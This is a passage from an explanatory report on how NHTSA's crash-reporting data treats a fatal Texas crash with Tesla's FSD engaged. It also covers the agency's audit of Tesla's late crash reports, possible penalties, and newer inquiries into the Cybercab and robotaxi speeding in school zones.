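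If the company learns materially new information about a crash, such as its severity or whether the system was engaged, it must also update the report by the 15th of the following month.

The Katy crash should appear in the public data as one fatal crash with a Level 2 system engaged, with no finding on who or what caused it. Tesla usually asks NHTSA to keep the crash narrative confidential. If it does so here, readers might not be able to tell from the entry that the driver had floored the accelerator.

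A count of deaths in crashes with FSD engaged should include Avila's, but it should not be described as a count of deaths that FSD caused. The same problem applies to crashes outside Katy. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on those crashes and on how little the redacted federal records reveal about such cases.

The data are also a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

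This could make Tesla look worse than its competitors, but Tesla misses crashes too. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that the company received automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an air bag or similar device. Air bags deployed in 18% of the crashes police recorded in 2021.

### Tesla's late crash reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA also opened an audit query into whether Tesla files its crash reports on time, after noticing that many described crashes from at least several months earlier. The rules at the time required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them.

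NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 such reports. Tesla told the agency that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. The explanation may be true, since Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch, as it might after discovering a backlog.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that September, asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and the date on which Tesla first learned of each crash. The agency had also received allegations that owners had told Tesla about Autopilot and FSD crashes that the company never reported, and it asked for a list of any such cases.

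Late reports can slow a defect investigation. One of the nine visibility crashes, a fatal crash in November 2023, is on the list of late reports. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on its visibility update the next day. The seven-month gap does not prove that Tesla broke the rules, because the deadline depends on when Tesla learned of the crash.

A company that reports late can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. One report a month overdue could cost Tesla up to about $836,000, which would matter little to the company. Many late reports could cost it far more, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

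The Katy crash would fall under this inquiry only if Tesla reported it late or incompletely, and there is no public evidence that it did. The public data may not resolve this, because NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each date in the reports.

### Developments since the crash

In July 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking. It had opened the case in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints about Model 3s and Model Ys from 2021 and 2022. Closing a case does not necessarily mean that the agency found no defect.

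Butler's car was too new to be covered by that investigation, and its problem was the opposite of unnecessary braking. Unnecessary braking may be one reason drivers keep a foot over the accelerator, but braking complaints alone would not show that this habit leads to pedal errors.

The agency's newer inquiries concern Tesla's driverless cars. On 3 September Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

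In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterward. Regulators wrote some of those standards for cars with a human driver. The audit will examine the technical data behind Tesla's certification and how much the company relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

On 9 October NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media videos, and no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a defect investigation, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

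Neither matter covers Butler's car, but both show how quickly NHTSA can act when it has a specific concern about Tesla. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have announced a recall from either of its FSD investigations or opened a defect investigation because of the Katy crash.
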